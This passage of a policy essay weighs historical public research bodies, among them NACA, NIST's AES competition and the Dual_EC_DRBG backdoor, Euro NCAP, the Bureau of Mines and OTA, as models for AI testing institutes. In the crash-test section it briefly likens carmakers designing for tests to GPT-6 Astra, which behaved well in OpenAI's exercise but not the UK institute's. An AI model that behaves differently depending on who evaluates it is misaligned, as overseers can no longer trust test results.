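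The Townend ring is a good reason not to give NACA all the credit, but it does little to weaken the case for public research, because it came from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which was also a government body. Without NACA, American makers might well have used the ring, which would have made the B-10 slower by 30 miles per hour.

Private engineers also did much of the later work. Engineers at the aircraft company Vought had worked out that Langley's early cowlings were often aerodynamically poor before Langley's own research showed it in the mid-1930s.

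Hansen concludes that NACA's publicists claimed more credit for the adoption than the agency deserved. They had an incentive to, because Congress had balked at paying for an even larger tunnel in 1928 but approved it a year later, once the cowling was famous. NACA's secretary, John Victory, kept compliments from industry and officials in a card file that grew to more than two feet high. Some came from people who depended on NACA for information, and Victory had drafted others for someone else to sign.

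### An open competition for a cipher

NIST, the agency that now houses the US center for testing AI, had a harder task in the 1990s because many of the companies it wanted to help distrusted the government. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) of 1977 was a cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. IBM had designed it with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes. The NSA reportedly changed part of the design without explaining why, and some businesses suspected a backdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the agency read their data. In 1993 the government added to the distrust by promoting the Clipper chip, an encryption device for which officials would hold spare keys.

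DES was also becoming easier to break. Its keys were 56 bits long, which allowed 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, different keys. In 1999 a team with nearly 100,000 computers found the right one in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys. At the same speed, a similar search for a 128-bit key would take 2⁷² times as long, or about 12 billion billion years.

In January 1997, NIST announced plans for a public competition to choose a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It received more than thirty sets of comments, according to Roback and Dworkin (1999), and held a workshop to discuss them before issuing the formal call for entries in September. Entrants had to publish their ciphers, and the winner would be free for anyone in the world to use.

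NIST received 21 entries and accepted 15, from researchers and companies in 12 countries. In August 1998, 200 cryptographers met in California to hear the designers defend their work. Each designer had a strong reason to look for flaws in the competing ciphers. Cryptographers in the audience, including rival designers, found a way to attack Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, almost as soon as its team had presented it. They all worked for free, and NIST could not have afforded to hire them. Their attacks were also more convincing than an internal review, because a skeptical company could read them.

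The five finalists included entries from three American companies, but NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST's evaluators rated Rijndael's security margin "adequate" and those of three other finalists "high". But Rijndael was simpler, needed little memory and, in one comparison, ran at least twice as fast as any other finalist. Choosing a cipher that is secure enough and efficient is sensible if the aim is for people to adopt it. The choice of a foreign design probably also made people less likely to suspect an American backdoor.

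### Adoption beyond government

AES became a federal standard in November 2001. Only federal agencies had to use it, but NIST expected private companies to adopt it voluntarily. Makers of encryption products were already competing to have them evaluated that June, when *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001) quoted a NIST official as saying that vendors "all want to be first". Governments in Europe and Japan later put AES on their own lists of recommended ciphers.

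Adoption was only partly voluntary. Companies that wanted to sell to the federal government, a huge customer, needed products with an approved cipher. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) also lists laws and rules from 1996 to 2004 that required encryption in health care, banking and other industries. Industry standards often pointed companies to NIST's ciphers to meet these requirements.

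Even so, many organizations delayed the switch, because replacing a cipher can mean replacing equipment and coordinating with everyone they exchange data with. They also had a stopgap called triple DES, which runs the old cipher three times. It was slow, but few of the organizations that Leech and colleagues surveyed had wanted anything stronger.

NIST paid for that survey to find out what AES had been worth. Among the 74 respondents who gave usable figures, the benefits were 29 times the cost of the program. That ratio implies a cost of about $30 million, valued as of 1996. The estimate for the whole economy was $250 billion, a ratio of 1,976 to 1. Nearly all of the $250 billion is extrapolated, since the estimate for all 169 surveyed organizations was only $8.8 billion, or 3.5% of the total.

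The estimates also depend on what companies would have used without AES. Schneier (2019), in *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, objected that people would have used other alternatives to triple DES. He had helped design one of the losing finalists and knew that other good ciphers were available. But he agreed that the benefits of a trusted common standard exceed its cost by orders of magnitude.

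His objection reduces the credit due to NIST but doesn't remove it. Several free or commercial ciphers existed before the competition, including Blowfish, IDEA and RC5, and none had replaced DES. Two banks that use different ciphers can't read each other's messages, however good the ciphers are. NIST didn't invent Rijndael, but it got almost everyone to agree on it. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid and Foti, 2021) likewise describes AES as the joint work of government, industry and academia.

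AI developers could in principle compete in the same way, by submitting safeguards for their rivals to attack, but the result would be less durable because a safeguard has to protect a new model every few months. A cipher stays the same once everyone has agreed on it, so twenty years of failed attacks are good evidence that it is secure.

### The random-number generator

NIST soon damaged the trust it had earned through the competition. In 2006 it published a standard with four methods for generating the random numbers that software needs to make keys nobody can guess. The NSA had promoted one of these methods, Dual_EC_DRBG.

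The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point is easy, but working out which number somebody multiplied it by is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the point sP and takes that point's horizontal coordinate as a new secret number, t.
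2. It calculates tQ and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output.
3. It starts again with t in place of s.

An outsider who sees the output can't work out t. But suppose that whoever chose the two points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From the output, that person can reconstruct the point tQ, after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the part the generator held back. Multiplying by d then gives

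d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP

The horizontal coordinate of tP is the generator's next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything it produces, including the keys.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out this possibility in 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of having the number, and NIST left the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The evidence for a backdoor is strong, but it remains unproven because nobody has publicly produced the number d for the standard's original points.

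People other than the NSA could also exploit the weakness. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q with a different point. Adoption by companies is therefore not enough to show that a public standard succeeded.

Within days of the 2013 reports, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. It also reopened the standard to public comment, and it removed the method from the final revision in 2015. A panel of outside experts recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and make its own judgments about the NSA's advice. NIST's 2016 rules for developing cryptographic standards emphasized openness. According to *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2021), NIST also set up a board to decide which standards to reexamine, and AES was the first. The paper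 attributes the need for such reviews to rapid progress in cryptography, so NIST might have created the board even without the scandal.

NIST still has to work with the NSA, which employs many of the government's best cryptographers. The US center for testing AI has similar ties, so if it recommends a safeguard that only people with security clearances have examined, developers will have some reason to wonder whether the safeguard also does something undisclosed.

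### Stars for crash tests

In car safety, the obstacle was that buyers had no way to identify a safer car. European manufacturers crash-tested their new models in the early 1990s but, according to Autocar, they tested against basic legal requirements and kept the results to themselves.

Researchers at the UK's Transport Research Laboratory, which the government owned until 1996, helped develop more realistic crash tests, then proposed using them to rate cars on sale and publishing the results. Their proposal became Euro NCAP, with support from the British government, other European governments, the European Commission, and motoring and consumer groups.

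Euro NCAP drove each car into a barrier at 64 kilometers per hour, with only part of the front hitting it, as in many real collisions. In a second test, a trolley hit the driver's door at about 50 kilometers per hour. Euro NCAP combined the results into a rating of up to four stars for how well the car protected the people inside.

In February 1997 Euro NCAP published its first ratings, for seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo did best, with three stars. The Rover 100 got one, and Rover stopped selling it within months. Carmakers attacked the tests as unfair. The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017) reports the industry's complaint that cars would have to be "built like battering rams" to pass. The Volvo S40 got four stars five months after the first ratings, although carmakers had said that no car could.

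The S40, usually cited as proof that the ratings worked, is weaker evidence than it appears. It was already on sale when the first results came out, and five months is too short a time to design a car. Its four stars showed that the manufacturers were wrong about the test, but did not show that the test had made the car safer. The Rover is also ambiguous evidence, because its design dated from 1980 and it was probably near the end of its production run.

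Renault is better evidence. Its Laguna got three stars, and Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* says that disappointment led the company to prioritize safety in later models. The next Mégane got four. In 2001 the redesigned Laguna became the first car to get five stars, on a scale that Euro NCAP had extended. What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* credits that result to better head protection in side impacts and seat belts that reduced chest injuries. Other manufacturers then began to compete for five stars, and several advertised their ratings.

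No law required manufacturers to get a good rating, but European directives adopted in 1996 did require new models to pass front and side crash tests from October 1998, so some of the improvement would have happened without Euro NCAP. The legal frontal test was easier, though, at 56 kilometers per hour instead of 64. Crash energy rises with the square of the speed, so Euro NCAP's test involved about 31% more energy. The legal test also gave only a pass or a fail, so manufacturers gained nothing under it by doing better than a pass.

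In 2000, the European Commission called Euro NCAP the most important single mechanism for making vehicles safer. The Commission was one of the program's supporters, so its assessment wasn't independent.

Published crash-test ratings avoid two weaknesses of voluntary AI testing. Crash testers can buy cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't keep an unsafe car from being tested. Anthropic, by contrast, could withhold Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. An AI developer can also get credit just for agreeing to a test, while a carmaker's credit depends on its score.

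### Ratings and real injuries

The European Commission reports that, on real roads, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than those with two stars or no rating. The Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall calculated this figure by comparing injuries between the two cars in the same collision. They found the difference in serious and fatal injuries but not in minor ones.

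The comparison is imperfect because unrated cars may have been older designs that would have done worse anyway, and because a heavier car protects its occupants partly at the expense of the people in the lighter one. The Commission also cites a 50% fall in the risk of serious injury in new models over about a decade, but that fall is even harder to attribute to Euro NCAP because it includes the effects of the new laws and every other improvement in car design.

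Manufacturers can also improve their ratings without making a car any safer. The Volvo S70 had three stars in 1998. When Euro NCAP added a test of a car sliding sideways into a pole, Volvo paid for one, and the S70 got its fourth star. According to Euro NCAP, the test demonstrated the value of an airbag that Volvo had fitted as standard since the 1998 model year. The test gave buyers better information about the car without changing the airbag.

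Some manufacturers seem to have designed for the test. The best evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers. In one of its frontal tests, a small part of the car on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating there. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened the side that the institute measured. GPT-6 Astra, which behaved well in OpenAI's own exercise but not in the UK institute's, may be a similar case. Euro NCAP has responded by continually adding tests and raising its standards, which works as long as the testers can stay ahead of the manufacturers.

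Buyers will also pay extra for a car that protects their own family, but far fewer will pay extra to protect a pedestrian. In the early tests, no car scored more than two points for protecting pedestrians, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Even the four-star S70, which protected a pedestrian's head well, protected the legs poorly. Public ratings of AI models would probably have the same gap between harm to customers and harm to everyone else.

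Governments eventually required carmakers by law to protect pedestrians. From October 2005, new car models in the EU had to pass tests of how badly they would injure a pedestrian they hit. In 2009, Euro NCAP combined its separate scores into one overall rating, so a manufacturer could no longer get five stars while ignoring pedestrian safety.

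## Public research that lacked powers or lost support: mines, medicine and Congress

In 1995 the US Congress voted to close the Bureau of Mines and the Office of Technology Assessment, and nearly closed the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research. The bureau had studied mining accidents since 1910, the office advised Congress on science, and the agency advised doctors on which treatments worked. All three hired experts, as NACA and Euro NCAP did. But coal operators could ignore the bureau for decades, and the other two had too few supporters when Congress cut budgets.

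### Coal dust and limestone

In the decade before 1910, accidents in American coal mines killed an average of more than 2,000 people a year, according to MSHA, the agency that now regulates mines. A series of huge explosions in December 1907 made mine safety a national issue. *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* traces the reform movement to a few federal officials who were already interested in the issue. After the explosions, newspapers and magazines demanded action, and politicians found it hard to oppose a new law.

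Mine owners helped shape the law that created the federal Bureau of Mines in 1910. Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Act of 1910* recounts that industry advocates, led by a former governor of West Virginia, proposed a government bureau that would study mines and make scientific recommendations to operators. Congress gave the bureau's staff no authority to inspect mines. The Cry Wolf Project considers higher output the bureau's main purpose and safety a distant second. That may be too harsh, since the law required the bureau to investigate mining methods "especially in relation to the safety of miners".

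The bureau's early safety research concentrated on explosions. Coal seams release methane, which the flame from a blasting charge can ignite. The blast lifts coal dust from the floor and walls, and the dust lifts more as it burns, so a small ignition can spread through a whole mine. The bureau opened an experimental mine near Pittsburgh and worked on explosives with a shorter, cooler flame. It also studied rock dusting, in which miners spread powdered limestone over the coal dust. The limestone absorbs heat and, if there is enough of it, puts out the flame.

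Rock dusting was much harder to promote than NACA's engine cover. It cost money all year without producing any coal, and an operator could easily skip it for years without consequence. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the cost was certain, the reduction in risk at any one mine was small, and miners and their families bore much of the loss from an explosion.

### Death rates and legal powers

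Congress added powers slowly. In 1941 it gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines, but no safety rules to apply there. Rules followed in 1947, but they could not be enforced and expired after a year. A 1952 law added enforcement to prevent major disasters such as explosions and fires (Forbes, 1954, *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*). The Coal Act of 1969 went much further, imposing fines for breaking the rules and requiring regular inspections of both surface and underground mines.

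Federal statistics on deaths and employment allow a rough comparison of these periods.

| Year | Federal powers introduced | Coal miners | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 miners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | None; research and advice only | 725,000 | 2,821 | 3.9 |
| 1941 | Right to enter mines | 547,000 | 1,266 | 2.3 |
| 1952 | Limited enforcement, aimed at disasters | 401,000 | 548 | 1.4 |
| 1969 | Fines and wider inspections | 133,000 | 203 | 1.5 |
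| 1980 | No change; shown for comparison | 253,000 | 133 | 0.5 |

Mining deaths fell by 55% between 1910 and 1941, when the bureau could only do research and give advice. A little under half of that fall came from having fewer miners. At the 1910 death rate, about 2,130 of the 547,000 miners of 1941 would have died, instead of 1,266. The rest of the fall came from a lower death rate, to which the bureau's research probably contributed. But the working day was also shorter by 1941, which lowers the rate per miner without making an hour underground any safer. Falling rock and coal killed far more miners than explosions did, usually one or two at a time.

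The rate fell by another 41% over the next 11 years, after inspectors gained the right to enter and inspect mines. But it is hard to say how much the inspectors achieved, because mine owners were also replacing hand labor with machines.

In the 17 years after 1952, deaths fell by 63%, but the number of miners fell by 67% as machines replaced people and customers switched to oil and gas. The death rate per miner rose slightly, so total deaths fell because the industry shrank, not because mining became safer. The law was aimed at disasters and evidently did little about the ordinary accidents that killed most miners.

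The best evidence that legal powers reduced deaths comes from the years after 1969, when deaths fell by a third even though employment nearly doubled. This comparison somewhat overstates the law's effect, because surface mining, which is less dangerous, was growing and the later employment figures include office workers. But those changes seem too small to explain a drop of about two thirds in the death rate over 11 years.

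Congress voted in 1995 to close the Bureau of Mines. It moved the bureau's programs to other agencies, most notably the federal institute for workplace safety research, according to ETHW's *U.S. Bureau of Mines*, an entry in an engineering-history wiki. Enforcement had passed to a separate agency in the 1970s, so mine inspections continued after the bureau closed.

### A guideline on back pain

Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989, with little opposition, to find out which medical treatments worked. The agency couldn't tell doctors what to do. It issued 19 guidelines on common problems, from bedsores to heart disease. For each one, it assembled a panel of outside experts to review the research and write the guideline.

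The panel on low back pain published its guideline in 1994. It found little evidence for surgery as a first treatment and advised doctors and patients to try other methods first, according to The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR*. The most sensitive subject was spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae so they no longer move against each other. The panel urged surgeons not to use it for acute pain, which is pain that started recently. Such pain often goes away without treatment, so researchers can tell whether surgery helped only by comparing similar patients who did and didn't have it. The panel found little evidence that fusion helped many patients.

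Spine specialists attacked the guideline as flawed, and a device maker sued unsuccessfully to stop its release, according to Meier's *New Effort Reopens a Medical Minefield*. A history quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record* says an association of back surgeons tried to get the agency defunded. Richard Deyo, a back-pain researcher who helped write the guideline, described "a well-organized letter writing campaign to Congress" in Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*. Deyo was defending his own work, and chiropractors compete with surgeons for patients, but his account fits the others.

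Republican lawmakers tried to eliminate the agency in 1995, but a handful of Republican senators helped save it. Washington Monthly reports that it lost 21% of its $159 million budget, which would have left about $126 million. An agency spokeswoman later told the trade magazine Managed Care, "We were cut in half," but she may have been exaggerating or counting something other than the whole budget.

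In 1996 the agency also stopped writing guidelines, the work that had caused the trouble. Instead, it paid research centers to review the evidence, left other organizations to turn the reviews into advice, and set up a public collection of guidelines written by others. It could no longer give Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, explicit guidance on which treatments to cover. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy", and renewed its authority with overwhelming support, according to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003).

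The connection with Medicare probably explains why a voluntary document caused such a fight. Surgeons could ignore the guideline, and many did, but not if it led an insurer to stop paying for fusions. A research body with no legal power can therefore make powerful enemies if someone who does have power might act on its findings. The patients whom the guideline would have spared an unnecessary operation mostly didn't know who they were, and they had no association to write letters for them.

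The agency had weaknesses of its own. In 1995 GAO, Congress's auditing office, testified that the primary care doctors it had spoken to didn't widely use the earliest guidelines. Deyo said that the back-pain guideline, over which surgeons nearly destroyed the agency, was out of date less than 18 months after its release, partly because the agency took so long to publish it.

The surgeons were only partly to blame. The new Republican majority was looking for agencies to cut, and Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in the same year, although no profession had campaigned against it.

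### How Congress got its own experts

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to take the government's scientific claims on trust. Much of their expert testimony came from the scientists who had proposed a program and would spend the money. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it early warning of the good and bad effects of new technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how OTA was designed to keep either party from controlling it. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and the chair alternated between the two chambers.

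A study usually began when a committee chair asked for one. OTA's staff then brought in contractors, advisers and outside reviewers, and wrote a report that set out the options and their likely effects without recommending any of them. The office released its reports to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in a little over two decades. At its peak it cost about $22 million a year and had around 140 permanent employees, and its full assessments took 18 months on average, according to Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*.

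OTA had no power over companies, but federal agencies had to give it information on request, and its board could issue subpoenas. This gave it a stronger right to information from the bodies it studied than the UK institute has from AI developers.

### What OTA changed

Some of OTA's reports had a visible effect on law. OTA found that Medicare would save money by paying for pneumonia vaccines and Pap smears for older people, and Congress passed both proposals. Many health organizations and members of Congress also liked the idea of screening older Americans for high cholesterol. Congress turned it down after OTA found that the screening would cost Medicare $5 billion and could not show that it would improve anyone's health.

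These are good examples because lawmakers had to decide a specific question and OTA gave them an inconvenient answer. Others had reached similar conclusions about some of the same proposals, so OTA's work wasn't necessarily decisive, but it did reach the people who were about to vote.

The largest claim is much weaker. During the debate over OTA's future, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican on its board, credited its warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation with helping to save $60 billion. The corporation was a federal program to make substitutes for imported oil. Graves and Schuman calculate that this alone would have paid for OTA for several thousand years. But oil prices fell sharply in the 1980s, which probably would have ruined the program even without OTA's warnings.

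Grassley also credited OTA with saving $368 million on the Social Security Administration's plan to buy computers. This claim is easier to believe, because the office studied one purchase by one agency. But most of the 750 documents had no such result. The Scientist wrote that an OTA report "occasionally" had a clear, identifiable impact.

### Why Congress closed it

Critics had complained about OTA since the 1970s. In 1979 Jim Sasser, the Democratic senator in charge of its budget, reported accusations that most of its studies ended up gathering dust in a warehouse. Supporters and opponents both thought it was too slow, since some reports came out after Congress had made its decision. Many Republicans also thought it leaned left. They particularly resented its criticism of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In a 1984 paper, the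 conservative Heritage Foundation praised OTA's independence and quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the missile shield.

Graves and Schuman think these complaints mattered much less than symbolism. Republicans had won the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years and promised to cut government. Speaker Newt Gingrich wanted to eliminate a congressional agency to give Republicans the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. OTA accounted for less than 1% of Congress's spending on itself and mainly served committees, whose budgets were also under threat. A Heritage representative told Congress that the office did "good work and useful work" but should still close.

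The vote didn't split neatly along party lines. Several Republicans defended OTA, while the Democratic senator Harry Reid called it a luxury. Its supporters nearly moved a smaller version, with $15 million instead of $22 million, into the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions on every subject. The Librarian of Congress, who oversaw the service, opposed the merger, and the plan failed.

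OTA served committees, and an ordinary member of Congress couldn't request a study. This gave it a small group of loyal users but left most other members with no reason to miss it. By contrast, manufacturers and the military both asked for NACA's work.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still legally exists with its powers intact, but it has had no money since February 1996. Legal authority alone didn't protect it, because its opponents only had to leave it out of a budget.

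### Partial replacements

Other bodies took over some of OTA's work. Congress at first asked for more studies from the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies, but requests soon fell to their earlier level. The Academies usually look for a consensus on what Congress should do, while OTA left the choice to lawmakers.

GAO began with a trial study in 2002 on using fingerprints and other biometric data at the border. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA's total of 750 documents isn't directly comparable because it included many short papers, but GAO was clearly working on a much smaller scale. In 2019, more than 20 years after OTA closed, GAO made a serious attempt to rebuild what Congress had lost. It created a larger science team and planned to expand it from 49 people to as many as 140.

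Meanwhile, Congress had become less able to use such advice. House committee staff fell by a third between 1994 and 1996, from 1,947 people to 1,306. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, Congress had cut both its outside source of knowledge and its capacity to absorb that knowledge.

AI has revived interest in restoring the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* (Tudor, 2026) argued for this in October. At the end of that month, a bipartisan group announced a proposal for a Congressional Office of Technology, according to *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026). Obernolte, one of the group's leaders, also sponsored the House bill on the US center for testing AI. Lawmakers have tried to bring back OTA before, as *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise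 office is underway* (Will, 2026) points out. In 2019 the House voted to give OTA $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

Demand is probably the main difficulty for a new office, as the title of the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) suggests. Members of Congress would need to bring the office questions early and keep coming back. Letting every member submit requests would give it more defenders, but OTA already received more requests than it could handle from committee chairs alone.

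### Six public bodies compared

The table puts these three bodies beside the three that industry followed more readily.

| Body | Usefulness to industry | Publication | Legal power | Political protection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NACA | Faster aircraft at little cost | Public reports; some findings went first to American firms | None over manufacturers | Manufacturers and the military wanted its work | Nearly universal use of its engine cowling |
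| NIST's encryption work | A free cipher that everyone could share | Open competition | Binding on federal agencies only | The government needed it for its own data | Worldwide use, then a loss of trust over a suspected backdoor |
| Euro NCAP | Good ratings helped to sell cars | Scores for named models | None | Several governments, motoring and consumer groups | Manufacturers competed for stars |
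| Bureau of Mines | Fewer explosions, but at a cost to operators | Research and advice | None at first; entry in 1941, enforcement in 1952 and 1969 | Strong after disasters, weak by 1995 | Closed; inspectors and safety research continued elsewhere |
| AHCPR | Helped insurers; threatened surgeons' income | Public guidelines | None; could advise Medicare | A few senators | Smaller budget; stopped writing guidelines |
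| OTA | Little direct use; served committees | Public reports | Information from federal agencies; none over companies | A few committees and senators | Closed; GAO took over part of its work |

Legal power doesn't explain why some of these bodies succeeded and others failed. NACA and Euro NCAP had no legal power over manufacturers, while OTA had a stronger right to information than either but still lost its funding. The successful bodies gave companies something they could sell or use, and those who benefited could often defend the budget. Rock dusting gave coal operators little to sell, and the back-pain guideline recommended less of the surgery that surgeons were paid to perform. Acting on much AI safety research also requires companies to spend money or wait, so its prospects may be closer to those of coal mine safety research than to those of aircraft engine research.

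Publication also helped some bodies and hurt others, and it seems to have helped most when readers could easily act on the findings. Carmakers came to compete for Euro NCAP's star ratings once buyers could see them. AHCPR also published its findings openly, but patients rarely choose an operation by comparing guidelines, and the surgeons kept opposing the agency.

### What the six cases cannot prove

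These cases can suggest explanations but can't establish which is right. Even if each of the first four features in the table were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. Several features also tend to occur together. A body that helps companies make money will usually have political supporters, so the comparison can't show whether its usefulness or its political support mattered more.

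The selection of cases makes the problem worse, because historians write about bodies that did something memorable. A fair sample would include public laboratories that did competent work for 30 years without changing an industry or causing a scandal, and nobody knows how common those are.

The three troubled bodies aren't really independent examples, either, because all were American and the same Congress cut or closed them in the same year. OTA might have survived without any change in its work if the 1994 election had gone differently.

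The verdicts also depend on when they are made. In 1940 a coal miner might have called the Bureau of Mines a failure, since it had spent 30 years giving advice that operators could ignore. By 1980, its research was supporting inspectors who could impose fines, and far fewer miners were dying. AHCPR seemed likely to be shut down in 1995, but four years later it had overwhelming support.

### How AI differs

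The first difference favors the testers because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, whereas the Bureau of Mines had to reach thousands of mines and AHCPR had to persuade doctors all over the country. A public institute can talk to all of these companies regularly, and a change to one company's procedures can affect a product with hundreds of millions of users. But each company also has far more money and political influence than a small mine did, and a tester who offends two of them may lose access to a large part of the field.

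Secrecy is a greater obstacle in AI than in mining. A mine inspector with a right of entry could see whether there was limestone on the floor, but outsiders can see a developer's unreleased models and training records only if the company chooses to share them.

AI also changes much faster than coal mining did. A 1941 coal mine would still have been familiar in 1952, but a developer may replace an AI model several times before a study of it appears. OTA needed 18 months for an assessment, and the back-pain guideline was out of date within 18 months.

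Harms from AI are also harder to count. The government recorded how many miners died each year, and those figures eventually showed that the 1952 law hadn't lowered the death rate. Nobody has a comparable figure for the most serious risks from AI, so a public body could spend ten years trying to prevent the wrong accident with no annual count to reveal the mistake.

These differences matter when choosing a historical model to copy. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares how governments and companies managed nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer suggests that the nuclear model might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, he thinks genetic engineering might be a better guide, and he advises caution about copying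 encryption. On this view, a closed model in a guarded data center and an open-weight model would need different precedents.

### An endowment instead of a budget

One way to prevent a repeat of OTA's closure in 1995 is to keep the research out of politicians' control. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, published in March 2026, Wallsten, the president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, proposes a permanent research institute outside government. It would have about 14 resident scholars and cost roughly $12 million a year, or 4.8% of a $250 million endowment. At the same rate, OTA would have needed an endowment of about $440 million to cover its last full budget.

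Wallsten wants the leading AI companies to provide most of the money. They would put it in an irrevocable trust and have no board seats or veto. The institute would sit outside the political capitals, and its scholars would choose their own research. They would study whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them, build mathematical models of competition between developers, and analyze governance failures. Wallsten's main precedent is the RAND Corporation, whose researchers worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1940s and 1950s.

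He argues that public bodies are politically fragile and gives the US center's change of name and mission as his strongest example. He also says the UK institute "suffered a similar fate" when it changed its name in 2025. That now looks wrong, because the British government has since given the institute more money and responsibility. An endowment would still have advantages over even a popular public body. Ministers couldn't cut its budget after an embarrassing report, and it wouldn't need to keep developers happy to get access to their next model.

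Such an institute would have no authority over developers and no access to their private models or data. It would have even less power over a company than the Bureau of Mines had in 1910, since it wouldn't represent a government that might later pass a law. Wallsten accepts both limits. He describes the institute's output as "analysis, not authority", and he thinks it wouldn't need developers' models or data because it would study the incentives of companies and governments, just as the RAND theorists didn't need enriched uranium for their work.

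This is a good answer for some of the work, such as modeling a race between two companies, which a scholar can do without access to either one's computers. It doesn't work well for the annual assessment of safety frameworks, because whether a framework constrains a company depends on private decisions, such as whether managers ignored a warning or quietly moved a threshold. From outside, a careful company that publishes little looks much like a careless one, a problem that already affected the attempt to score companies on their White House commitments. RAND's researchers also had more access than the comparison suggests. They worked under contract to the Air Force, and their study of bomber bases drew on secret military information.

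An endowment could also remove a useful pressure. OTA closed partly because too few members of Congress needed it, but an endowed institute could go on publishing for decades even if nobody needed it. Wallsten proposes that the founders revise or abandon the design if the research hasn't demonstrably informed a single policy, regulation or company decision after five years. That is a stricter test than most public institutes have accepted, but the scholars would be judging their own usefulness unless the founders brought in outside reviewers, as he recommends.

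The proposal would therefore work better alongside a public institute than in place of one. The endowed scholars could criticize developers and ministers without fearing for their budget, while government testers did the work that requires access to a model. The endowed institute would cost $12 million a year, less than a fifth of what Britain spends on its public institute.

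## What would have happened without public money

Wallsten wants AI companies to pay for independent research without interfering in it. Companies and charities already pay for much safety research, so some of the changes that public bodies take credit for would probably have happened anyway. How many depends on what companies choose to study and on how well private evaluators could replace a public institute.

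### What companies study and neglect

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server for papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents, found 80, and put each into the category it fit best. Fifty were about either better ways of training models on human feedback (31) or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (19). None were about AI control or about keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other.

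Companies often have commercial reasons to work on popular areas of safety research. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a chatbot more useful to customers and less likely to offend them. Delaney and colleagues considered such incentives and named three areas that companies would probably continue to neglect: interactions between AI systems, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms", which are simple demonstrations of deception or other bad behavior on which researchers can test safety methods.

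They left AI control off that list even though it had no papers, which implies that they expected companies to have reason to take it up soon. If they were right, OpenAI and Anthropic might well have deployed their control monitors without the UK institute's research, though perhaps later.

Safety by design was on the list, but when ARIA funded it through Safeguarded AI, developers had little use for the original plan. Public funders will often face this problem. They can be most confident that their money adds something when companies ignore a subject, but companies may be ignoring it because they wouldn't use the results.

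In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

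After dividing the credit for jointly written papers, the study found 67 company papers and 217 university papers on these subjects. Only six of the company papers dealt with how AI influences people's behavior. But the subjects made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities', so academics had neglected them almost as badly.

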